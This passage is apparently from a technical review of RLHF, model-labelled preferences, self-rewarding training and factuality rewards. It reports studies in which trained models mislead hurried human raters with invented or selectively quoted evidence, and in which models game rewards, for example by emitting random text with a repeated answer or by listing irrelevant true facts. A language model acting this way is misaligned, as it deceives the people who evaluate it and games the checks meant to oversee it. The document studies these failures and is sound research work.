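| General, reading | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Task-specific, reading | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Two easiest tests, programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in the mix of right and wrong answers can't explain why the rate rose.

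Even before RLHF, the reading evaluators were not very accurate. Their error rate was 41% to 43%, and guessing would give 50%. After RLHF with the task-specific reward, it was 58.5%, worse than guessing. If about half of the model's answers were correct, the evaluators approved wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than right ones. Using approvals like these to select training answers makes a model less accurate with every round.

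Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more errors after RLHF, depending on the run, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people. The programming result is the least certain statistically (p = 0.049), because it is based on ten people. The evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the trained model's output. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

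Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes, but the confidence figures from the programming task are hard to interpret because the payment scheme could reward overstating confidence. An evaluator who thought a verdict had an even chance of being right would expect to earn $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

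After RLHF, wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence, which was invented or selectively quoted. Wrong programs became harder to read but still passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained models using correctness as the reward, and evaluators judged the models' outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the other rewards. Reinforcement learning therefore didn't make the models as misleading when the reward was accurate.

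However, approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, the reward covered only the choice of answer, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. A developer who chose between these models by approval could have picked the less accurate one. In programming, training on correctness made evaluators more confident and better calibrated.

### The failed replication

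Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in the ICLR 2026 blog track. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they object that Wen and colleagues described their training as standard RLHF when its code contained what would count as major bugs in a real system.

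Chandna and colleagues found two problems in the reading task. First, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so it could score how plausible the argument sounded but could not check it against the text. Second, the code cut the story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model being trained. They asked GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it judged that about 86–88% did not contain enough information to settle the question.

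A rerun of the original code reproduced the rise in reward and the slight fall in accuracy. But each trained model gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the published starting model chose B for 88.5% of questions. A model that always gives the same letter scores about 50% on a balanced two-option test, however good or bad its arguments are, so accuracy had little room to change.

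Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model under training. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer inputs. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's prompt. To measure the effect of the full story, they ran a version with the new model and prompts but the original limits on what each model could read.

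| Setup | Accuracy after RLHF |
|---|---|
| Original study | About 50%, from about 52% |
| New model and prompts, story missing or cut short | Close to guessing, with no decline |
| New model and prompts, full story | 72%, from 49% |

With the full story, training with a reward model fitted to general human preferences made the model much more accurate. Most of this gain came from access to the story, since accuracy stayed close to guessing without it. The slight decline in accuracy disappeared even before the story was restored, so either the newer model or the new prompts removed it, but Chandna and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately.

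Their replication covers only one of the three training setups, and they did not repeat the human study, so it doesn't show whether people would find the new model's wrong answers convincing. The figures also differ slightly within the article. In an appendix, accuracy rises from 36% to 70% during training. Incomplete responses, which were common early in training according to the appendix, probably explain why accuracy started well below 50%.

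The corrected setup also included a quotation check that the original lacked. Its prompts describe a system that matches each quotation against the story and labels it verified or unverified, and they instruct the reward model not to trust unverified quotations. This makes invented evidence less rewarding, so the improvement may come partly from this check and partly from the reward model's access to the story.

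### What survives the dispute

Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design. Chandna and colleagues report that Wen's team defended shortened inputs and incomplete information as realistic features of human evaluation. Wen added that the human judges in an earlier study of the same dataset had not seen the full story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other sources of information, and that Wen and colleagues' published study never mentions these limits.

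A table in the study's appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage. But it also leaves the passage out of the trained model's inputs, so readers could easily have taken the omission for shorthand.

The defence is partly convincing for the reward model, because real raters often work quickly. Wen and colleagues point out that public votes frequently come from anonymous users who spend about a minute on a comparison. But even a hurried rater who has the passage can look up a suspicious quotation, while a reward model without it can't check anything. A closer simulation would give the reward model the full story and train it on votes from people who had only skimmed it.

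The defence is weaker for the model under training, because cutting its copy of the story doesn't imitate any limit on human raters. The cut prevents the model from earning the reward by being right, which leaves persuasion as the main way to improve its score. Accuracy rose in the run trained on correctness, which complicates this criticism somewhat. If that run used the same shortened stories, the model could still learn something about which answers were right, and the reward model's missing story would be the more important flaw.

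The measurements of the evaluators don't depend on how the models produced their answers. People with three minutes and access to the passage approved 65% to 70% of the trained models' wrong answers, compared with 41% to 47% of the starting models'. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing to hurried readers, but poor evidence that RLHF usually does this in reading comprehension when the models can see what they need.

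The programming result is also weakened, but less so. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. They did not rerun this task without those limits. The programming reward's main weakness was that it checked only the two easiest tests, but Wen and colleagues disclosed this and based it on how evaluators actually worked.

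The outcome depends largely on the information available to the raters and the reward model, as Lang and colleagues' theory of partial observation would predict.

Other training runs also suggest that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. On Marketplace, one of the paper's benchmarks, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. This result doesn't depend on Wen's code, but it measures the language of the responses, not whether people could detect the errors.

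### Helping raters check

If limited information causes the mistakes, raters should do better with more time, sources or assistance. The correct answers in QuALITY came from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit, so careful readers can answer these questions. But those readers answered the questions directly and did not have to resist a persuasive argument for the wrong option, so their answers don't show how much extra time would have helped the evaluators.

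Adding more hurried raters is a poor substitute. Suppose five people judge each answer independently, each with the same chance of error on every question, and the majority decides. The majority would be wrong about 33% of the time if each person's error rate were 40.8%, as in the reading task before RLHF, and about 66% of the time if it were 58.5%, as after training with the task-specific reward. Real raters also tend to make the same mistakes, so voting is less useful than this calculation suggests.

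Tools help raters only if they use them in a way that exposes the error. The programming evaluators could run any test they liked, but some wrong programs passed every one of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. Giving evaluators those tests would have exposed the error immediately, but a developer who has them can use them as a verifiable reward instead of human ratings.

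Access to sources matters most for claims that look checkable. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which describes the study by Wen and colleagues as the closest prior result, applies this point to invented references. Raters must look up a reference to tell whether an answer is sourced or merely looks sourced, and preference pipelines skip that step because it is expensive. Sharma and colleagues deliberately kept their crowdworkers off the internet, so their experiment tests unaided judgement and can't show how much a search engine would have reduced the errors.

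Sharma and colleagues had the Claude 2 reward model score conversations that began with a short added exchange, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Selecting replies by these scores consistently gave less sycophantic results than selecting by the model's ordinary scores. It still did much worse than a selector that always preferred the truth, because asking for accuracy doesn't supply knowledge the model lacks.

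Another idea is to warn raters with an automated detector. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. This kind of probe had scored 99.3%, where 50% is guessing, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when it saw a certain trigger. It did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' own RLHF-trained model, whose errors had not been planted deliberately.

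Models can also help raters by splitting a task into smaller parts, writing test cases, pointing out flaws or debating each other in front of the rater. The studies of debate that Wen and colleagues cite have mixed results. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that two-turn debates did not help people answer hard reading questions, while Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers.

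Model-written critiques raise a further problem, because the rater must also decide whether to believe them. Wen and colleagues say that Saunders and colleagues (2022) tested critiques on subtle, misleading errors, but that most studies of assisted rating have not. Wen and colleagues did not give their own evaluators critiques, so the false positive rates they report are for people rating without this help.

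## Training experiments with preference labels written by models

Developers often replace human raters with a model instead of helping people judge better. The model costs far less and can read a whole passage in the time available, but it may still fail to identify the correct answer. If models also wrote the responses, perhaps no one has checked any of the training data.

### How a model labels a comparison

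A judge model receives a prompt, two responses and written instructions, and picks the better response. The developer then trains on these choices as if people had made them. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) gave its judge a description of the task, the end user's principles for a good response, and a few worked examples.

Judges often favour a response because of its position, so researchers commonly ask twice, reversing the order of the responses the second time. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) counts a judge as right if it picks the correct response both times, or picks it once and declares a tie once, and as wrong if its two verdicts contradict each other.

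Anthropic popularised AI feedback in 2022 with Constitutional AI. People wrote a set of principles, and a model used them to criticise and revise its own answers. The revised answers became training data. A model then used the same principles to choose the better response in each pair, and its choices replaced human preference labels. Manning's *Synthetic Data*, an overview of a textbook chapter, describes Constitutional AI as the earliest large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF.

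Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found that reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) performed about as well as ordinary RLHF on summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Taking scores directly from the judge model during training worked better than fitting a reward model to its labels. These tasks have no answer key, so the result doesn't show whether the model's labels favour true answers.

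### Human, model and mixed labels

Xu and colleagues compared label sources on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, and TL;DR, a collection of Reddit post summaries. GPT-4o first labelled every pair. These baseline labels matched the human choices for 74.7% of the dialogue pairs and 78.8% of the summary pairs.

To find pairs that GPT-4o had probably mislabelled, they then fitted a reward model to its labels and sorted the pairs by how far the chosen response outscored the rejected one. A large gap suggests that the label follows a strong pattern in the data, while a small or negative gap suggests it conflicts with one. They automatically reversed the labels with the most negative gaps and sent the next group to people to label. They then fitted a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the model labels they trusted most.

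After several rounds, people had labelled only 6% of the dialogue pairs and 7% of the summary pairs, but agreement had risen to 89.6% on dialogues and 88.0% on summaries. Having people label the same number of random pairs instead produced about a sixteenth of the gain on dialogues and a fifth on summaries.

Xu and colleagues next trained a model with DPO on each set of labels. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare each model's outputs with those of the same model before preference training.

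| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, dialogues | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o plus human labels on suspect pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Training on GPT-4o's labels produced no improvement on the dialogues by this measure, even though about three in four of the labels matched the human choice. On the summaries, training on GPT-4o's labels came within a point of training on human labels.

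The targeted mixture beat even the fully human labels. Xu and colleagues attribute this to noise and bias in the human data, which their filtering reduced. The judge was another model, so it might have favoured labels that reflected a model's preferences. But GPT-4o's own labels did worst, so such a bias probably explains little of the difference.

The agreement figures are surprisingly high, given that the reward model in the study by Sharma and colleagues predicted only about 71% of the choices in Anthropic's data. The human labels that Xu and colleagues used may have been unusually consistent. Their "accuracy" measures agreement with those labels, and their win rates measure a model's preferences, so neither measures whether the answers were correct.

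The training algorithm also affects how model-written labels compare with human ones. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used a probe on a model's internal activations to label pairs from HH-RLHF. With IPO, a variant of DPO that limits how far training separates the two responses, human evaluators preferred the probe-labelled model to one trained on all 50,000 original labels in 76.2% of comparisons. With DPO, the probe-labelled model did worse than the one trained on the original labels, though it clearly beat a model trained on random labels. The paper describes this human evaluation as small, but the results are still a reason to doubt any general ranking of human and model labels based on a single algorithm.

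Preferences curated by people and models together can also produce good reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trained reward models on such preferences. On a private test set, its reward models agreed with people 71.0% of the time at 1.7 billion parameters, 75.6% at 4 billion and 81.2% at 8 billion.

### How often judges recognise the correct answer

To test correctness separately from preference, Tan and colleagues collected hard questions with known answers, including college-level exams, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it had answered both correctly and incorrectly. From these they built 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge could learn little from differences in style.

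GPT-4o scored 50.9% as a judge with a simple prompt, and 56.6% when prompted to work out its own answer first. A judge that guessed independently each time would pick the correct answer in both orders only 25% of the time, so GPT-4o had some ability to recognise correct answers, although Tan and colleagues describe the 50.9% score as no better than random guessing.

The five reward models scored between 59% and 64%. These models rate each response separately, so the order of the responses doesn't affect their ratings and guessing would score 50%. The scoring rule therefore explains part of their apparent advantage over GPT-4o. On programming problems, four of the five scored exactly 50%.

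Judging was about as hard as solving. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly. For GPT-4o, the figures were 54.6% and 56.6%. The difference varied by subject. GPT-4o was much better at judging mathematics than at solving it (75.0% compared with 58.9%), but worse at judging code than at writing it (59.5% compared with 73.8%).

These models are old, so their scores understate what current judges can do. Even then, extra reasoning raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini from 70.6% at its lowest reasoning setting to 80.9% at its highest.

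*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used a harder format, in which a reward model or judge must pick one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

| Reward model or judge | Factuality | Mathematics | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 84.6% | 77.6% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% | 89.8% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% | 74.9% | 41.9% |

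The small Skywork model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on factuality but lost to it on mathematics, so a judge's overall score is a poor guide to which questions it judges reliably. For factuality, Malik and colleagues labelled a response accurate or inaccurate when two language models independently agreed, and checked only a sample by hand. If both models made the same mistake, a judge would lose points for being right. The mathematics labels are more reliable because the researchers checked every example.

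A reward model's high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a good policy either. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models of the time, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with performance after RLHF. Scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly with results from best-of-n sampling, but performance after RLHF also depended on the match between reward model and policy, and could drop significantly if the two came from different model families.

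### Length, style and the judge's own text

Judge models can disagree because they detect different qualities in a response or because they give the same qualities different weight. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by having 21 judge models compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, detail and correctness.

When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two judges with severe position bias and any verdict that changed with the order of the responses. Agreement was much lower on factual accuracy (64.2%) and on whether the final answer was correct (66.0%) than on most other attributes, such as harmfulness (91.5%).

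The judges also weighted correctness differently. Cao and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted each judge's overall choices from its verdicts on individual attributes. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy. These weights describe the judges' choices but may not reflect how the models make them.

A developer can adjust the weights without retraining the judge. When Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to each dataset's reference labels, average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. The method can increase the weight on correctness, but it can't correct a judge's verdict that a false statement is true.

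The reference labels also have biases. Longer responses tended to win in the Nectar dataset and lose in the PPE Best-of-K dataset, so a judge fitted to Nectar would learn to reward length, and one fitted to PPE Best-of-K would learn to penalise it.

Judges may also favour text from their own model. Tan and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this "self-enhancement bias". To keep it out of their main test, they took both responses in every pair from GPT-4o. They also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less accurate on its own text, judging 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly but only 44.8% of the pairs it had written itself. The gap is partly by design, since the pairs come from questions that the model that wrote them sometimes gets wrong, but a model that grades its own training data faces the same difficulty.

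### Testing the rule of thumb about noise and bias

According to Manning, errors in human preference labels are mostly random (high noise, low bias), while errors in model labels mostly lean in the same direction (low noise, high bias). The overview recommends sending hard or sensitive cases to people and the rest to models.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose people pick the wrong answer 30% of the time on every question, at random. A judge model is always right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the other 20%, so more of its labels are correct than people's. The starting policy is wrong 10% of the time, and RLHF runs at β = 0.1. With enough human labels, the policy's error rate falls almost to zero. With the judge's labels, it rises to about 20%, because the policy learns all of the judge's mistakes.

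In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) tested this by corrupting correct labels for mathematics answers. They measured the cosine between the direction in which the corrupted labels would change a model's parameters and the direction in which the correct labels would change them. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means that training on the corrupted labels would push the model partly the wrong way.

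| Share of labels reversed | Reversed at random | Reversed by a rule about length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

These estimates are corrected for sampling noise, so they can slightly exceed 1. Random errors shrink the expected step but don't change its direction. At a 30% error rate, the expected step is 40% of its normal size. The rule marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as correct, so its errors pushed the model in a similar direction and added up.

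This confirms that bias is worse than noise at the same error rate. The evidence is mixed on whether people have low bias and models have low noise. Cao and colleagues found that each judge's weights were highly reproducible across different halves of the data, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99, but differed considerably between judges. That fits consistent but biased labels. However, position bias makes some judges label inconsistently.

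Whether people are biased depends on the target. They have no bias by definition when their votes define the right label, as in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, but they can be heavily biased when the target is the truth. The hurried evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues approved wrong answers more often than right ones after training, an error too large to be noise. The rule is therefore reasonable advice for matching people's taste, but a poor guide to accuracy on questions that people find hard.

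Rewards from real models also did less damage than the artificial rule. A public reward model with 3 billion parameters had a cosine of 0.98, close to 1 but measurably below it. Wilson and colleagues measured this before training on mathematics problems, so it doesn't show what happens when a policy optimises against the reward model for a long time.

### When a model rewards itself

A developer can train a model on preference labels without an outside judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had a model answer prompts and judge its own answers, then trained it on the resulting preferences and repeated the process. Lee and colleagues found that training on AI feedback could beat supervised fine-tuning even when the judge was an exact copy of the starting policy.

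Gains from this kind of loop can level off quickly. When Xu and colleagues removed the human labels and let the reward model correct its own training data, agreement with people on the dialogues rose from 75.0% to 75.7% in five rounds. With human labels on suspect pairs, agreement reached 87.7%.

For questions with a short final answer, a model can reward itself by majority vote. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, samples 64 answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct, and rewards the answers that match it. It trains on the test questions without their correct answers. Wilson and colleagues report that this training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 66.4% to 85.2%.

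For a single question, the reward strengthens the model's most common answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this answer's probability converges to 1 whether or not it is correct. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 35% of the time, training raises accuracy to 100%. If the two figures are swapped, accuracy falls from 35% to zero.

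*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors in these labels into sampling variation and bias. Sampling variation occurs because the most common answer in a small sample may differ from the answer the model is most likely to give. Bias occurs when the model's most likely answer is wrong. For example, suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 55% of the time. With ties broken at random, a vote among 16 samples picks the wrong answer about 35% of the time, and a vote among 64 does so about 21% of the time. If the model gives the correct answer only 45% of the time, the larger vote is wrong more often, at about 79% compared with 65% for the smaller vote.

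Wang and colleagues note that a developer generally can't identify the bias without outside supervision. Their method makes training more cautious on questions where the vote is close, and it matched or beat the strongest earlier method in 24 of 30 tests. But it deals only with the effects of sampling variation.

### When the gains reverse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards based either on a majority vote among the model's own answers or on known answers. When trained on MATH problems or past AIME competition questions, the self-trained model matched the peak accuracy of the model trained on known answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached about 75% of that model's final performance after 400 to 600 steps, and then its performance collapsed.

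During the collapse, the model's self-assigned reward rose suddenly while its accuracy on test problems fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This maximizes the reward, because identical answers always agree with the majority.

A model can learn to give wrong final answers that earn reward even while its reasoning still makes sense. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions. In two examples, the model had to find how much sucrose a solution needed and the maximum speed of a wheel. Its working contained the correct results, 68.4 grams and a formula for the speed, but it gave 0 as the final answer to both. Every sample gave 0, so the answer earned full reward.

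Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies for the collapse. Stopping training early worked well, and known answers to 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to find a good stopping point. Training only on the third of problems with the strongest majorities delayed the collapse and required no known answers.

They also took the majority labels from the original model and kept them fixed, which made training more stable, with similar accuracy. However, Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels moved the model much less in the direction that training on known answers moves it, even though they were nearly as accurate as fresh labels. Fixed labels prevent a model from changing its answers to agree with itself, but also from benefiting from its own improvement.

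Training on a small dataset may reduce the risk of collapse. The model that Shafayat and colleagues trained on 30 AIME test questions did not collapse, probably because it soon gave the same answer to each question every time and had nothing more to learn from the reward. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), a study of rewards that need no labels, reports early success followed by collapse, and finds that small datasets prevent it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead monitors each question, tracking how dominant the leading answer is and how often it changes, because the reward is reliable only while the correct answer leads.

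Confidence rewards replace the vote with a measure of the model's certainty about its own output. They don't need a short final answer, but they introduce a shared bias by favouring confident responses on every question. Wilson and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.90 for one such reward, INTUITOR, on a small Qwen model, and 0.97 after they controlled for length. On two instruction-trained Llama models, the length-controlled cosine was only 0.76 to 0.79. The cosine for majority vote was close to 1 on every model they tested.

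### New ability or sharper guesses

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) explains the gains from self-reward as "sharpening". A model may rate correct answers highly but rarely produce them, because finding its highest-rated response among all possible texts takes too much computation. Training on its own ratings makes the model produce highly rated responses more often. This explanation is close to the elicitation view of post-training, but adds that the gains are limited by the quality of the model's ratings.

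Sharpening on each question separately can't explain everything, though. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority votes and tested it on the hardest level of MATH-500. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of these problems, none of which were used in training. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was correct on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce.

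They attribute this to training on many questions at once. All questions share the same parameters, and with typical batch sizes, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong label therefore does little harm if the other labels in the batch move the model towards better reasoning. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and the update still favoured the correct answer on 82% of them.

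Most of the improvement was still sharpening. Across all 500 problems, majority-vote rewards raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 percentage points, but raised the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers by only 2.6 points. Training on known answers raised these accuracies by 26.2 and 9.9 points, respectively. Users who ask for one answer would notice little difference between the two models, but training on known answers did much more to correct the wrong answers the model gave most often.

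The choice of model may inflate these results. Shafayat and colleagues also used a Qwen model. Wilson and colleagues cite Shao and colleagues (2025), who found that Qwen models improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness, so some of the gain may come from training itself rather than from the votes. Wilson and colleagues also measured the direction of training on Llama models and again found that majority votes agreed with known answers, but they didn't train those models.

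They expect majority votes to fail when the model makes the same error on many questions, as with popular misconceptions, or when repeated training on the same questions lets errors accumulate. The experiments did not test this prediction, because they used math problems and the model's mistakes varied from problem to problem.

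## Training experiments that reward checked answers and checked facts

Rewarding a model for answers that pass an outside check can correct mistakes that voting among the model's own answers leaves in place. Checking a mathematics problem may take only an answer key and one line of code, but a developer who wants to check a biography or a medical explanation first has to break the text into pieces small enough to check.

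### Ranking responses by their facts

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, turned fact-checking into ordinary preference pairs without any human labels. For a prompt that asks for a short biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, their procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes ten biographies.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each biography into single claims, such as that Ma was born in Paris.
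3. A small model trained for fact-checking compares each claim with Ma's Wikipedia article.
4. The biography's score is the share of its claims that the article supports.
5. In every pair of biographies with unequal scores, the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen response, and DPO trains the model on these pairs.

The responses and labels are all synthetic, but the labels carry information from Wikipedia that the model may lack.

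A second version needs no source. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as which instrument Ma plays, and a Llama model answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of those answers that match the most common one. This measures how consistent the model's answers are, not whether they agree with the claim. If a biography calls Ma a flautist and all 20 answers are "cello", the false claim gets the highest possible score.

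The table shows the average number of right and wrong claims per response for models built on Llama-2 7B.

| Model | Biographies: right / wrong | Share right | Medical answers: right / wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 64% |
| Llama-2-Chat (RLHF) | 19.0 / 6.4 | 75% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 64% |
| Pairs ranked by Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 90% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78% |
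| Pairs ranked by consistency | 11.3 / 2.1 | 85% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70% |

Training on the Wikipedia-ranked pairs produced more correct claims and fewer wrong ones than instruction tuning alone. The comparison with Llama-2-Chat is less fair, because Meta trained Llama-2-Chat as a general assistant, while Tian and colleagues trained their model on the same two kinds of question they tested. When they used the Wikipedia ranking to train Llama-2-Chat further, wrong claims per biography fell from 6.4 to 4.1, but wrong claims per medical answer hardly changed.

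Human evaluators confirmed the main result. Using the Wikipedia article as a reference, they rated the accuracy of biographies from the Llama-1 version at 58% before factuality training and 85% after. The writing also became plainer, and GPT-4 rated the trained model as less conversational on about three-quarters of a small set of questions.

### Fact pairs and preference pairs on the same model

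Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) compared this kind of training directly with ordinary preference training in *FLAME*. They ran DPO from the same instruction-tuned Llama-2 70B model with different sets of pairs. For the preference pairs, the model rated its own responses by how well they followed the instruction, as in self-rewarding training. For the fact pairs, a checker scored the share of correct claims in each response. The win rate below is the share of 805 general instructions on which GPT-4 preferred a model's response to that of the model trained on preference pairs alone.

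| Pairs used for DPO | Right / wrong claims per biography | Share right | Change in length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 / 26.8 | 44.7% | – | 27.1% |
| Preference only | 24.6 / 35.0 | 42.3% | +22% | 50.0% |
| Facts only | 19.8 / 23.9 | 47.1% | −5% | 40.8% |
| Both | 23.7 / 30.3 | 44.9% | +14% | 51.7% |

After preference training, the judge preferred the model's answers much more often, but each biography contained about eight more wrong claims and three or four more right ones. Wrong claims also became more common on two other sets of factual questions, while the share of right claims rose on one set and fell slightly on the other. Preference training therefore made the model say more, but didn't reliably make each claim less accurate. Adding fact pairs removed more than half of the extra errors without lowering the win rate.

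An earlier trial by Lin and colleagues on Llama-2 7B is more relevant to synthetic data. The pretrained model wrote biographies that were 55% accurate with retrieved documents and 39% accurate without them. The researchers used the biographies written with documents as chosen responses and the unaided ones as rejected responses. After DPO on these pairs, accuracy was only 24%. When they instead used only the model's unaided biographies, ranked by accuracy, the trained model reached 42%, slightly above the original 39%.

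Lin and colleagues suggest that the better biographies contained facts the model didn't know, so training on them taught it to state things it had no basis for. The training did harm even though the labels were right on average. Distilling a more knowledgeable teacher carries the same risk, however carefully the teacher's answers are checked.

Both methods credit or penalise whole responses. *Mask-DPO* (2025) instead labels each sentence as correct or incorrect, then trains only on the correct ones in the chosen response and the incorrect ones in the rejected response.

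### Rewarding facts during reinforcement learning

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. Reinforcement learning has to score new responses throughout training, and a thorough fact-check used to take about two minutes per response. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut this to under five seconds by extracting and checking claims in parallel against web search results. Their reward for a response with T claims, of which the search results support F, is

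F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge model prefers it to the original model's response, otherwise 0)

The first term rewards accuracy, the second detail and the third relevance. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different combinations of these terms and tested the resulting models on six sets of questions that call for long answers. The win rate here compares each trained model with the original model.

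| Training | Claims supported | Supported claims per response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| DPO on fact pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The judge liked the most accurate model least, and in this case its preference was reasonable. In an early run, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Every claim was checkable and true, but few concerned Wildes. Adding a small preference term (μ = 0.1) largely stopped this and lowered accuracy by less than two points compared with the accuracy-only reward.

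Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding only accuracy teaches models to say less, since one safe fact is easier to get right than fifty. But their own accuracy-only run produced more supported claims, probably because of the "+ 1" in the reward formula. A response with one correct claim scores 0.5, while one with 45 correct claims out of 50 scores 0.88. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) finds the same built-in preference for more claims in FactGRPO, a later method.

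The study's main weakness is that no person checked the results, because human fact-checking would have cost about $4 per response. Training and evaluation used different checker models but the same method, VeriScore, so the trained model may partly have learned which errors that method misses.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a factual checklist with a preference reward for readability and a penalty for length. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which presents a medical model, groups repeated claims and weights them by importance, so padding an answer with safe claims earns little reward. Checks work best when the complete source is available. *KuaFu* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about long logs of users' behaviour, using a reward model that compared each answer with the full log. The share of answers containing fabrications fell from 33.5% to 4.5%,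 while completeness barely changed.

### Exact rewards for mathematics, code and short answers

Mathematics and code allow a simpler reward because a program can check the answer. The program's pass-or-fail score replaces r in the RLHF objective, and the rest of the training can stay the same. Chen and colleagues trace the name "verifiable rewards" to the team behind Tülu 3. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends these rewards wherever a task allows them, because a program always gives the same answer the same score, uses almost no compute, and is harder for a policy to exploit than a learned reward.

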